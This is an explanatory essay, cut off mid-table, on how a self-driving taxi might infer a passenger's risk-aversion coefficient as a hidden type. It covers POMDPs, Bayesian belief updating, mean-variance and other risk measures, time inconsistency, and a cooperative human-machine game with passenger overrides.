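# Inferring a passenger's attitude to risk in autonomous driving: the risk-aversion coefficient as a hidden type

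## The problem, and the tools for planning under uncertainty

Inferring a passenger's attitude to risk is a planning problem for self-driving cars. For example, a driverless taxi may have to choose for its passenger between a road that is faster on average and one that is more predictable. Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern (2017), in *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems*, give a numerical example of such a choice. The risky route has a mean cost of 30 and a variance of 400, and the steady route has a mean of 35 and a variance of 100. Cost can stand for fuel, tolls or time.

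The mean, or expected value, is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities: E[X] = Σ p·x. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean: Var[X] = E[(X − E[X])²]. A road that takes 10 minutes half the time and 50 minutes the other half has a mean of 30 and a variance of 400, because both outcomes lie 20 minutes from the mean. A road that takes 25 or 45 minutes with equal odds has a mean of 35 and a variance of 100. (Plenty of other distributions would fit the same two figures; these are just the simplest.)

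Now suppose her check-in desk closes in 48 minutes. The steady road always gets her there on time, and the risky one makes her late half the time. If she is only going home for the evening, the risky road saves her five minutes on average, and she may not care about the spread. The right choice depends on the passenger, and even complete knowledge of the two distributions would not tell the car which passenger it is carrying. A human taxi driver can ask, or notice that she keeps checking her watch. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* that removing the driver also removes the person who interpreted and responded to passengers' needs.

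The missing quantity is the passenger's risk-aversion coefficient, θ, which is the weight she puts on the variance of a trip's cost relative to its expected value. Only she knows how she feels about risk on the road, so the car has to infer θ from what she does while it is already driving her. The standard tools for this kind of problem were developed decades before self-driving taxis.

### From visible states to hidden ones

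A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes. It has four main parts. The states are the situations that can arise (for the taxi, which junction it has reached). The actions are the options in each state. The transitions give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The costs are the time or money that each step takes from the passenger. Many authors use rewards instead of costs, which only flips the sign. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the planner doesn't need a record of how the car got there.

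That property makes the problem solvable backwards from the destination. If V(s) is the lowest expected cost of finishing the trip from state s, then

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

In words: the best action has the smallest sum of cost now and expected cost later.

An MDP assumes that the decision-maker can see the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden, and the decision-maker gets observations that are only probabilistically related to it. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) described the general framework. Operations researchers then developed it on problems such as machine maintenance, where a controller sees a machine's output but not its internal condition. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra,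 1998) brought those techniques into artificial intelligence.

For the taxi, the hidden part of the state is the passenger's value of θ. Game theorists call this her type, meaning something she knows and the other party does not. The basic model keeps θ fixed for the whole trip, unlike the hidden condition of a machine, whose parts wear out between inspections. To stay manageable, the model also allows only a few candidate values, two in the simplest version, and the car starts with a probability for each. These probabilities are the prior, and Capponi and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer might set them.

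Once the passenger does something informative, Bayes' rule turns the prior into an updated set of probabilities:

P(type | action) = P(action | type) · P(type) / P(action)

Suppose, for illustration, that the car initially considers a passenger equally likely to be bold or cautious, and that cautious passengers choose the steadier of two routes 80 percent of the time, while bold ones choose it 30 percent of the time. If she picks the steadier route, the probability that she is cautious rises from 0.50 to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73. A second identical choice raises it to about 0.88. The probability changes because the two types choose the steadier route at different rates; if both chose it equally often, it would stay at 0.50.

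The standard term for the car's current set of probabilities is its belief. In this case, it is just two numbers in memory that add up to one.

### Why the belief can serve as the state

When information is hidden, a good plan can include actions that are worth taking only for what they reveal. The textbook case is the tiger problem, which Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) use as the running example in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening, which points to the correct door 85 percent of the time.

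With even odds, opening either door has an expected value of −45. After one growl from the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still a bad bet. A second growl from the left raises the belief to about 0.97 and the value of opening the right-hand door to about +6.7. Listening doesn't change where the tiger is, but it is worthwhile because it changes the belief.

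This suggests the trick that makes POMDPs tractable, at least on paper: forget the hidden state and plan over beliefs instead. For that to give an ordinary MDP, the belief has to do the jobs of a state. The car always knows its own belief, so nothing about it is hidden. Bayes' rule computes the next belief from the current one, the action and the new observation, with no need for the earlier history; statisticians call the belief a sufficient statistic for that reason. And the expected cost of an action follows from the belief too, as an average of its costs in each possible hidden state. The backward recursion carries over with b, the belief, where s used to be:

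V(b) = min over a of [ C(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

Here C(b, a) is the expected immediate cost, o is an observation and b′ is the belief after observing o. For a taxi whose passenger is one of two candidate types, the enlarged state is a junction plus the probability that she is cautious. Being at the fork with a probability of 0.50 and being there with a probability of 0.88 are different states and may have different best actions.

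However, the planner now faces infinitely many states, because the belief can be any number between zero and one. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* showed in 1973 that, with finitely many decisions left, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief. In the tiger problem, for example, the value of opening the right-hand door is 110p − 100, a straight line in the belief p. Each other option has its own line, and the best option at any belief is the one with the highest line there. A computer can store these lines, but it may need a great many of them. By the worst-case formula that Lauri and colleagues give, the tiger problem's 3 lines for one remaining decision become 27 for two and 2,187 for three, before the algorithm discards those that are never best. They put the practical limit of exact methods at a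 few dozen states. Larger problems need approximations, usually a sampled search over the beliefs that the agent could reach from its current one.

Some approximations ignore the value of gathering information, which is what matters here. QMDP, a popular one, plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. A taxi using it would still update its belief about the passenger whenever she acted, but it would never sacrifice any reward to learn more about her.

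Accounting for risk adds another difficulty. The recursion above minimises an expected total, which can be split into the current step and the rest, but the variance of a whole trip cannot always be split this way. Capponi and colleagues include the belief in the state as described, but acknowledge in their conclusion that the method has difficulty when risks are correlated over time, as when heavy traffic at one hour makes heavy traffic at the next more likely.

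### Two parties acting on one vehicle

In the taxi problem, the passenger and the car share control of the vehicle, so the next state depends on both their actions. The next state s′ has probability P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴹ), where s is the current state and aᴴ and aᴹ are the human's and the machine's actions. In the 2017 model, the car chooses a direction or a stop in each period. The passenger either does nothing or sends a signal that replaces the car's choice, at a small fixed penalty to her. Her signal both controls the car and gives it evidence about her type.

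*Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also sets up its problem as a POMDP, in which software breaks a passenger's instruction into an ordered series of driving behaviours. The belief covers the state of the drive, and the acceptable level of risk is a bound in the formula, whereas the taxi model treats the passenger's own attitude to risk as an unknown to be learned.

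### Other drivers are a different unknown

In most POMDPs for driving, the hidden quantities are outside the car. In the survey by Lauri and colleagues, they are usually the intentions of other drivers and pedestrians, and whatever a building or a truck blocks from view.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, tested how much it helps a car to infer other drivers' dispositions. Their simulated car had to cross a four-lane freeway from the rightmost lane to the leftmost within 1,000 metres. The other drivers ranged from timid, aiming for 27.8 metres per second and a two-second gap to the car ahead, to aggressive, aiming for 38.9 metres per second and a one-second gap. The car observed positions and speeds exactly but had to infer the dispositions.

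One baseline planner assumed that everybody drove normally. It often reached the far lane but caused many unsafe situations. Another treated each driver's disposition as random noise redrawn at every step, so it could not learn how a particular driver behaved. It could be very safe, but it never reached the far lane more than 80 percent of the time. Compared with these baselines, the full POMDP planner typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half. Its advantage over simpler inference was smaller when drivers' traits were correlated, so that a fast driver also followed closely. In that case, estimating an average disposition and planning around it did nearly as well.

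These results come from simplified simulations. The simulated drivers never crash ("unsafe" means hard braking or very slow driving), and their behaviour comes from models that engineers built to study traffic flow. The paper identifies these driver models as the study's main weakness. Performance fell when the simulated drivers varied more than the planner's prior allowed, but not when they varied less. This seems a good reason to avoid too narrow a set of candidate values for θ, although the experiment included no passengers.

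Two recent papers continue the work on other road users. The planner in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) calculates another driver's acceleration from the change in velocity and uses it in Bayes' rule to update a belief about that driver's hidden parameter. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) adds active probing, in which the car acts to make other people's intentions clearer.

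The passenger problem borrows this machinery, but the passenger's θ affects the costs rather than the transitions. Another driver's aggressiveness affects the transitions because it helps predict where that car will be in two seconds. θ changes which outcome counts as good, so it would matter even on an empty road. The passenger may also provide less evidence, since she can sit still for the whole trip, while another driver has to keep moving and so produces data continuously. But she wants the car to get her attitude to risk right, which gives her a reason to teach it that another driver may lack.

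### Where the idea came from

That reason to teach is central to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from her behaviour. The paper argues that using this method to build a helpful robot has two flaws. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that copies her goals might try to get coffee for itself instead of for her. The second is that the method assumes she acts efficiently, as if nobody were learning from her. Someone showing a robot how to make coffee will explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are, which takes longer than just making the coffee.

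Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead propose a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter that only the human knows, and the robot learns about it while helping her. Earlier work on assisting people with hidden goals had modelled the person as part of the environment. In this game she is a decision-maker, and she teaches the robot because doing so raises the reward for both. They also proved that there is an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so the enlarged-state trick still works with a second player.

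Both players in that game care only about averages, so it can represent a passenger who dislikes risk only as someone with a slightly higher average cost. Capponi and colleagues kept the game's structure and added risk aversion, with self-driving taxis and automated investment advice as applications. They distinguish context-driven risk, which is uncertainty about the trip as the passenger weighs it, from human-driven risk, which is the car's uncertainty about the passenger's type. The car can reduce human-driven risk by observing the passenger, but doing so doesn't change the traffic. If both parties are indifferent to both risks, the model becomes the 2016 game again.

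More recent work uses far more evidence about passengers. Luo and colleagues collected 1,120 descriptions of driving situations from 226 adults and trained a language model to infer a passenger's state, including her risk tolerance, from her words, emotions and circumstances. On 240 held-out descriptions, the model matched the reference label for risk tolerance 90 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent before training. The reference labels came from another language model's reading of what participants wrote about themselves, so the 90 percent figure measures agreement with that model's reading and does not show which road the participants would take. The trained model also outputs a label, whereas the taxi model would keep a probability for each type.

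The phrase "context-dependent risk preference" is used ambiguously across this literature. It can mean that the context changes the risk, as when rain or roadworks raise the variance of a route and a passenger with an unchanged θ reacts to the higher variance. It can also mean that the context changes the passenger's attitude, so that the woman whose check-in desk is about to close has a higher θ than she had the evening before. The 2017 model covers the first meaning and holds θ fixed. So does *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which learns a passenger's preference weights by Bayesian updating and explicitly assumes that they stay the same throughout each experiment. The two cases can look identical to the car. If she turns down the risky road on a wet morning, the car has to decide whether to revise its estimate of the road's risk or its estimate of her θ.

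## What a risk-aversion coefficient measures

A car that compares two roads for a passenger needs a single number for each road. Capponi and colleagues get it by adding a penalty for variance to the average cost:

score = E[C] + θ · Var[C]

Here C is the total cost of the trip and θ is the passenger's risk-aversion coefficient. The road with the lower score is better for her. Formulas that use rewards instead of costs subtract the variance penalty. Harry Markowitz introduced this trade-off between average and variance in 1952 for choosing investments.

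For a passenger with θ = 0.01, the risky road scores 30 + 0.01 × 400 = 34 and the steady one scores 35 + 0.01 × 100 = 36, so the car should take the risky road. With θ = 0.05, the scores are 50 and 40, so it should take the steady road. The scores are equal when 30 + 400θ = 35 + 100θ, which gives θ = 5/300, or about 0.017. Passengers below that value prefer the risky road and those above it prefer the steady one, so passengers with θ = 0.02 and θ = 0.2 both prefer the steady road.

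θ works like a price. It is the number of minutes that a passenger would add to her average trip to get rid of one unit of variance. The steady road removes 300 units and costs five extra minutes, so it is a good deal for anyone willing to pay more than 5/300 of a minute per unit. The score has a simple reading too. A trip with no uncertainty scores exactly its own length, so a passenger with θ = 0.05 finds the risky road as bad as a guaranteed 50-minute drive.

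Some choices don't fit any value of θ. Suppose there were a third road with a mean of 33 and a variance of 300, which is faster on average than the steady road and less variable than the risky one. At the switching point it would score 38, worse than the 36.7 of the other two, and at every other value of θ at least one of them would also beat it. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (Piribauer, Sankur and Baier, 2022) gives a similar example, in which one of four actions is not the best at any level of risk aversion. If a passenger did choose the third road, that would be a reason to suspect that the formula doesn't describe her.

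### The unit of θ

The mean is in minutes and the variance is in minutes squared, so θ must be in units of one over minutes for the two terms to be added. If the car switches to seconds, the risky road's mean becomes 1,800 and its variance becomes 1,440,000. The mean has grown by a factor of 60 and the variance by a factor of 3,600, so θ must shrink by a factor of 60 to give the same ranking. A passenger with a θ of 0.05 per minute therefore has a θ of about 0.00083 per second.

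Because of its unit, the effect of θ also depends on the size of the stakes. If all the times are ten times longer, the means are 300 and 350 minutes and the variances are 40,000 and 10,000. The passenger with θ = 0.01, who took the risky road before, now gets scores of 700 and 450 and should take the steady one. Many people may be bolder about short trips than about long ones, but the formula builds this in for everybody.

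When a trip has several kinds of cost, such as time and tolls, Capponi and colleagues let θ be a list, with one weight for the average of each cost and another for its variance. Using a single θ requires first converting the tolls into minutes.

Coefficients from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Naghshvar, Sadek and Wiggers (2018), in *Risk-averse Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving under Uncertainty*, scored a simulated car's manoeuvres by their expected value minus α times their variance. In one test, a stationary object might lie just beyond the car's 60-metre sensor range. With α = 0 the car averaged 23.2 metres per second, which requires a safe distance of 76 metres. With α = 0.01 it slowed to 19.2 metres per second, which requires 53 metres. Raising α to 0.1 hardly changed the speed, but the worst jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) rose from 3 to 4 metres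 per second cubed. The researchers warn that a very large α harms robustness, because the variance then dominates the mean. Engineers choose this α, whereas θ describes the passenger. The α also multiplies the variance of a combined penalty for danger, discomfort and slow driving, so a value of 0.01 is not comparable to a passenger's 0.01 per minute.

### Three axioms, and two examples that break them

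The model in Capponi and colleagues requires the passenger's scoring rule to be a convex risk measure (and the car has one of its own, over types of passenger). A risk measure ρ turns an uncertain cost into one number. To count as convex, it must satisfy three axioms:

- Monotonicity: if Z costs at least as much as Z′ in every possible outcome, then ρ(Z) ≥ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost a adds exactly a to the risk, so ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
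- Convexity: ρ(tZ + (1 − t)Z′) ≤ tρ(Z) + (1 − t)ρ(Z′) for every t between 0 and 1.

In *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing*, Cominetti and Torrico (2013) apply monotonicity and translation invariance to route choice. Monotonicity means that a traveller never prefers a road that is slower in every outcome. Translation invariance means that if two roads lead into the same stretch with a fixed travel time, that stretch should not affect the choice between them. Convexity comes from finance, where it rewards diversification. It matters less to a single passenger, who can't split a trip between alternative routes.

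Capponi and colleagues offer two examples of convex risk measures, the mean-variance score and expected disutility. Neither satisfies all three axioms in general.

The mean-variance score satisfies translation invariance, because a fixed extra cost doesn't change the variance, and it satisfies convexity, but it violates monotonicity. A gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise is never worse than a certain cost of 10, and is sometimes better. The gamble has a mean of 9 and a variance of 9, so it scores 9 + 9θ, while the certain cost scores 10. When θ exceeds 1/9, the gamble therefore gets the worse score.

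This happens because a good surprise increases variance as much as a bad one. Raising one possible cost c slightly changes the score in proportion to 1 + 2θ(c − E[C]), which is negative for any outcome more than 1/(2θ) below the average. For θ = 0.05 the limit is 10 minutes. If the risky road takes either 10 or 50 minutes, its lucky outcome is 20 minutes below average, past the limit. A road that took 14 or 50 minutes would be worse, but it would get a better score, 48.2 instead of 50. The problem can therefore appear at ordinary values of θ, including the higher of the two in the running example.

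Expected disutility is E[g(C)], where g is a rising convex function that converts cost into displeasure. It satisfies monotonicity and convexity but usually violates translation invariance. If g(c) = c² for costs above zero, a certain cost of 10 has a disutility of 100, and adding 5 to the cost raises this to 225, not 105. Adding the same cost to two options can also change their ranking. If both roads in the running example were five minutes shorter, the risky road would have a mean of 25 and the steady one a mean of 30. E[C²] is the squared mean plus the variance, which gives 1,025 for the risky road and 1,000 for the steady one, so the passenger would prefer the steady road. If a shared five-minute stretch were then added to the end of both, the figures would be 1,300 and 1,325, and she would prefer the risky road.

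Cominetti and Torrico consider translation invariance very plausible for drivers, and it seems right for most trips, but deadlines are an exception. For the passenger whose check-in desk closes in 48 minutes, a shared five-minute stretch would turn the steady road's 45-minute outcome into 50, so the road would no longer always get her there on time. She would then have good reason to reconsider her choice, but under any translation-invariant measure, including mean-variance, her preference would stay the same.

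### How a plan can reverse midway

So far the car has chosen a road once and stuck to it, but a different problem arises if it can make further decisions along the way. Suppose θ = 0.1 and the only uncertainty is a traffic jam, which adds 0 or 20 minutes with equal probability. The mean delay is 10, the variance is 100 and the score is 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20.

Now let the car adopt a strange plan: if there is no jam, it will waste four minutes by driving round the block. The trip then costs either 4 or 20 minutes, with a mean of 12 and a variance of 64, and the score falls to 18.4. Judged at departure, the wasteful plan is better. (The best plan of this kind wastes a full 10 minutes and scores 17.5.)

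Then the car arrives and the road is clear. No uncertainty remains, so driving on has a cost of 0 and circling the block has a cost of 4. The passenger now wants to drive on, although θ and the formula haven't changed. This is called time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best at the start includes steps that are no longer best when the time comes to take them.

The arithmetic behind the reversal is the law of total variance. If I stands for what the car learns along the way, then

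Var[C] = E[Var(C | I)] + Var(E[C | I])

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after the news, and the second is the uncertainty about what the news will be. In the example, all 100 units of variance are in the second term. At departure, the plan can reduce this variance by making the good news slightly less good, but once the news arrives, the second term drops out of the calculation. A sum of average costs has no such term, which is why the ordinary backward recursion works for averages.

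Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, describe the same behaviour in terms of rewards. A decision-maker who has done unexpectedly well early on may seek losses to keep the variance small. Piribauer and colleagues showed that in problems with non-negative rewards and no fixed limit on the number of steps, the optimal plan earns as little as possible once the accumulated reward passes a certain bound.

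Plans can reverse like this even without the correlated traffic that Capponi and colleagues mention, since the jam example contains only one random event. Their taxi example mostly avoids the problem because the costs of different road segments are independent, and the strategies depend on the car's position and belief but not on the trip's cost so far. The car can't react to a lucky first segment, so the variance of a route is the sum of the variances of its segments.

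### Keeping track of the cost so far

The standard remedy is to add the accumulated cost to the state. The taxi's state would then contain the junction, the belief about the passenger and the minutes already spent. Two taxis at the same junction with the same belief could have different best actions because one was lucky and has spent fewer minutes so far.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a small example of how this memory can remove variance. The first stage pays 0 or 1 with equal odds, and in the second stage the decision-maker can take a reward of 1 or refuse it. A decision-maker who remembers the first reward can take the second after a 0 and refuse it after a 1, so the total is always 1 and its variance is zero. This is impossible if the choice depends only on the current stage.

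Memory alone doesn't quite restore the recursion, because the variance also depends on the mean of the whole plan, including branches that never happen. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, get around this with a basic fact: the variance of C is the smallest possible value of E[(C − y)²], and y = E[C] is where the minimum occurs. So the planner guesses a number y, which they call a pseudo mean, and minimises

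E[C + θ(C − y)²]

With y fixed, this is an ordinary average of a quantity the car can calculate on arrival from the accumulated cost, so the backward recursion works again. The planner then replaces y with the mean cost of the plan it has just found and repeats the calculation.

In the jam example, the plan without waste has a mean of 10 minutes. If y is fixed at 10, the best plan wastes 5 minutes on a clear road, which raises the mean to 12.5. If y is then fixed at 12.5, the best plan wastes 7.5 minutes, and further rounds approach the optimal waste of 10 minutes.

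Xia and Yu proved that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, this procedure stops at a local optimum, a plan that small changes cannot improve but that may not be the best overall. In their tests, the procedure always found the best plan for investment and queueing problems but only local optima in inventory management.

The remedy corrects the calculation, but the answer is no more sensible because it still sends the car round the block. A car that planned again at every junction could drop the detour once it detected a clear road. Its passenger would surely be happier, even though her score at departure would be 20 instead of 17.5, and this is a reason to doubt the score.

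### How hard the planning is

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any plan has at least a given average reward and at most a given variance. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Their proof takes a problem known to be hard, splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, and turns it into a planning problem. In the planning problem, a process ends at once with a total of zero half the time. Otherwise, it goes through one stage for each number, and at each stage the planner must either add the number to the total or subtract it. The variance of the total is zero only if the additions and subtractions cancel, which means that the added numbers and the subtracted numbers have equal sums. A program that could always find a zero-variance plan when one exists could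 therefore also solve the splitting problem.

It is hard to determine whether a plan can achieve a chosen average total reward with a variance below a chosen limit if the plan may depend only on the time and the current state, even when all the numbers are small. If the plan can also use the accumulated reward, and the rewards are whole numbers, Mannor and Tsitsiklis have an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the numbers. This is tolerable for a taxi that counts whole minutes, since a trip of at most two hours has at most 121 possible values of accumulated cost at each junction. But the planner must track the accumulated cost in addition to the belief, which already makes the state space large.

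Piribauer and colleagues study a version that is closer to route planning because it runs until the traveller reaches a destination, however many steps that takes. They show that deciding whether the best mean-variance score reaches a given threshold is EXPTIME-hard, so the time needed in the worst cases provably grows exponentially. They also show that a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time if variance only breaks ties between plans with equally good averages.

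These are worst-case results, and the problem is easy to solve on small maps. If segment costs are independent and the car doesn't change its route in response to the cost so far, it can set each segment's length to its mean cost plus θ times the variance of that cost, then run any shortest-path algorithm.

### Alternatives to variance

Several other measures are meant to penalise risk without the odd behaviour. The table shows their scores for the jam example. A measure that rewards waste has a lower score in the last column.

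| Measure | Definition | No waste | 4 minutes wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance, θ = 0.1 | E[C] + θ · Var[C] | 20 | 18.4 |
| Semi-variance, θ = 0.2 | Like mean-variance, but only costs above the mean count | 20 | 18.4 |
| Mean absolute deviation, λ = 0.5 | E[C] plus λ times the average distance from the mean | 15 | 16 |
| Threshold penalty, λ = 1, t = 15 | E[C] plus λ times the average excess over t | 12.5 | 14.5 |
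| Entropic risk, β = 0.2 | (1/β) · ln E[exp(βC)] | 16.6 | 16.7 |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 0.5 | Average of the worst half of outcomes | 20 | 20 |

Replacing variance with semi-variance, which ignores good surprises, doesn't fix the problem, because wasting time on clear days raises the mean and so brings the jam closer to it. Capponi and colleagues mention one-sided penalties of this kind. Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, were surprised to find that, however small the penalty, there are problems in which the best plan under semi-variance turns down further rewards after a good start.

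They had more success with the mean absolute deviation, which grows in proportion to the distance from the mean instead of its square. If λ is at most 1/2, there is always an optimal plan that keeps collecting rewards after a good start, and they showed that this limit is exact. But the limit also restricts how cautious a passenger can be. With the simplest distributions for the two roads, the risky one scores 30 + 20λ and the steady one 35 + 10λ. These are equal at λ = 1/2, so no passenger within the limit strictly prefers the steady road. The measure is also hard to compute, even for a fixed plan.

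Baier and colleagues also studied a penalty for outcomes worse than a fixed threshold, t. This penalty avoids the waste and is easier to optimise than the other measures in their paper. Setting t = 48 suits the passenger with the check-in desk particularly well, but the car would need information about the desk.

#### Entropic risk

Entropic risk exponentiates costs so that large ones count for more, averages them, and then takes a logarithm to get back to minutes. As β approaches zero it becomes the plain average, and as β grows it approaches the worst case. It satisfies all three axioms. When costs follow a normal distribution, it equals E[C] + (β/2) · Var[C], which is the mean-variance score with θ = β/2. For the two-outcome roads, the two measures are close when aversion is low. Entropic risk with β = 0.02 gives 33.9 and 36.0, while mean-variance with θ = 0.01 gives 34 and 36. At β =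 0.1 the risky road's entropic score is 43.2, compared with a mean-variance score of 50. The entropic score never exceeds the worst outcome, however large β is.

Its other advantage is that it fits the backward recursion without any accumulated cost in the state:

V(s) = min over a of (1/β) · ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(β[c(s, a) + V(s′)])

The cost so far cannot change which action is best, because the exponential of a sum is a product, which makes it a factor common to every action. For the same reason, the entropic risk of a route with independent segments is the sum of the segments' risks. Cominetti and Torrico proved that entropic measures are the only translation-invariant risk measures based on expected utility.

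The drawback is how fast the exponential grows. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) cites the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem that even slight risk aversion over moderate costs implies absurd risk aversion over large ones. A passenger with β = 0.1 per minute seems reasonable at the fork. But if she faced a 1 percent chance of a 300-minute delay, the formula implies that she would accept a guaranteed delay of about 254 minutes to avoid it.

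#### Conditional value at risk and coherent measures

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst α fraction of outcomes. With α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and smaller values of α describe more cautious people. For the two-outcome distributions in the running example, the preference switches at α = 2/3, where both roads have a CVaR of 40. Since α is a fraction, it stays the same whether the car measures time in minutes or seconds.

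CVaR never ranks a road that is worse in every outcome above the alternative, but it can rank two roads equally when one is better. With α = 0.5, it depends only on the worse half of cases, so the four wasted minutes don't affect it. Planning over several steps still requires keeping track of the accumulated cost, because an extra minute matters only if the total ends up in the bad tail.

Adding the same stretch of road to two routes can also reverse the choice between them. Cominetti and Torrico show this first for the mean plus the standard deviation, where the lower total is preferred. A road with a mean of 11 and a variance of 1 has a total of 12, so it is preferred to one with a mean of 10 and a variance of 5, which has a total of 12.2. If both continue along the same independent stretch, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, the totals become 22.7 and 22.6, and the second route is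 preferred. For normal distributions, CVaR is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so it has the same flaw. Mean-variance doesn't, because the variances of independent stretches add, so the shared stretch raises both totals by the same amount.

CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means that it satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. Positive homogeneity means that doubling every cost doubles the risk. Subadditivity means that the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks. Every coherent risk measure is also convex. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that roboticists should choose their risk measures by axioms like these rather than by custom.

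A theorem from finance shows that every coherent measure is equivalent to taking a set of possible probabilities and calculating the average cost under the worst of them. CVaR with α = 2/3, for example, allows the probability of any outcome to rise by up to half. The chance of 50 minutes on the risky road can then go from 0.50 to 0.75, and 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40, as before. A coherent measure can therefore describe either someone who dislikes risk or someone who doesn't trust the stated probabilities. Singh and colleagues chose coherent measures for this reason when they modelled people in a driving simulator.

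The extra flexibility makes the hidden type bigger, because the car must learn a whole set of probabilities for a general coherent measure but only α for CVaR. Positive homogeneity is also questionable for travel, and Cominetti and Torrico single it out as unnatural there. It implies that a passenger who chooses the risky road when it might take 50 minutes must also choose it when every time is ten times longer, whereas a fixed θ of 0.01 predicts that she would then avoid it.

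## The passenger and the car as a single partially observed decision problem

The passenger and the car both influence the driving, so each has to allow for what the other will do, but only the passenger knows her risk-aversion coefficient θ. Capponi and colleagues model this as a game with a fixed number of periods. They then replace the two players with one imaginary planner, which turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

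### The parts of the game

| Part | What it is | In the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| States | Situations that both players can see | The junction the car has reached |
| Car's actions | What the car can do in each period | Drive north, south, east or west, or stop |
| Passenger's actions | What she can do in each period | Nothing, or an override naming one of the car's five actions |
| Types | Candidate values of θ | 0.01 and 0.05 |
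| Transitions | Probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | The car follows the override if there is one, and otherwise its own choice |
| Costs | What each period costs, possibly in several currencies | Time, tolls or fuel, plus q for each override |
| Prior | Probability of each type before the trip | A setting that might come from the manufacturer |
| Passenger's risk measure, ρ_θ | Turns the distribution of total cost into one score | E[C] + θ · Var[C] |
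| Car's risk measure, ρᴹ | Turns the scores of all the types into one number | The average, in the paper's own calculations |

Stopping at a destination earns a reward, which counts as a negative cost. The same model therefore covers a passenger who could go to a nearby restaurant or to a better one further away.

Both players see every junction so far and every action either has taken, but only the passenger sees θ. She can also work out the car's belief, since she sees everything the car sees, so her strategy can give an action for each combination of junction, belief and θ. The car's strategy depends only on the junction and the belief. Tracking the car's belief is demanding for the passenger, because she has to know the prior and apply Bayes' rule in her head.

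An override adds a fixed penalty q to the trip. This raises the mean by q and leaves the variance unchanged, so it raises the passenger's score by q whatever her θ is. Suppose q is one minute, and call a passenger with θ = 0.01 bold and one with θ = 0.05 cautious. The bold passenger scores the risky road at 34 and the steady one at 36, so moving the car to the risky road is worth two minutes to her. The cautious passenger scores the roads at 50 and 40, so moving the car to the steady road is worth ten minutes to her. Both would therefore accept the one-minute penalty to override the car when it chooses the road they like less.

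The passenger's risk measure handles context-driven risk. The car's handles human-driven risk by combining the scores that the different types would give the trip. The car minimises

ρᴹ( ρ_θ(C) )

working from the inside out. If the car learned θ, only one score would remain and the outer measure would have nothing to do.

### Why a shared aim still leaves a game

The passenger and the car share the objective of minimizing the passenger's loss on the trip, so they would agree on every turn if the car knew θ. A car that doesn't know θ has to use one default for every passenger it might be carrying. If it defaults to the steady road to suit more cautious passengers, a bold passenger has to spend a minute overriding it, which raises her loss from 34 to 35.

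The car's objective combines several scores, only one of which matters to the passenger. Their strategies also depend on each other. Whether an override is worth making depends on how the car will respond to it, and the car can interpret her silence only by considering when she would have overridden.

In the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, both players receive the same reward, so the first source of conflict is absent. The 2017 game reduces to that one if the passenger judges a trip by its expected cost and the car averages over types. The car would then have nothing to learn if there were only one kind of cost, since E[C] doesn't depend on θ. With several kinds of cost, θ also includes weights on their averages, so a risk-neutral car might still have to learn how many extra minutes a passenger would accept to avoid a toll.

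Even when the human and the robot have identical rewards, two pairs of strategies may be equally good, and the human might follow one pair while the robot follows the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem to later work. Their optimal pair is the best that the human and the robot could do if they agreed on a plan before the human learned θ.

### How the car can treat an unknown passenger

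Suppose nine in ten passengers are bold, one in ten is cautious, and, for now, nobody can override the car. The best road then depends on how the car combines 34 and 50 for the risky road, and 36 and 40 for the steady one.

| Car's measure over types | Risky road | Steady road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 35.6 | 36.4 | Risky |
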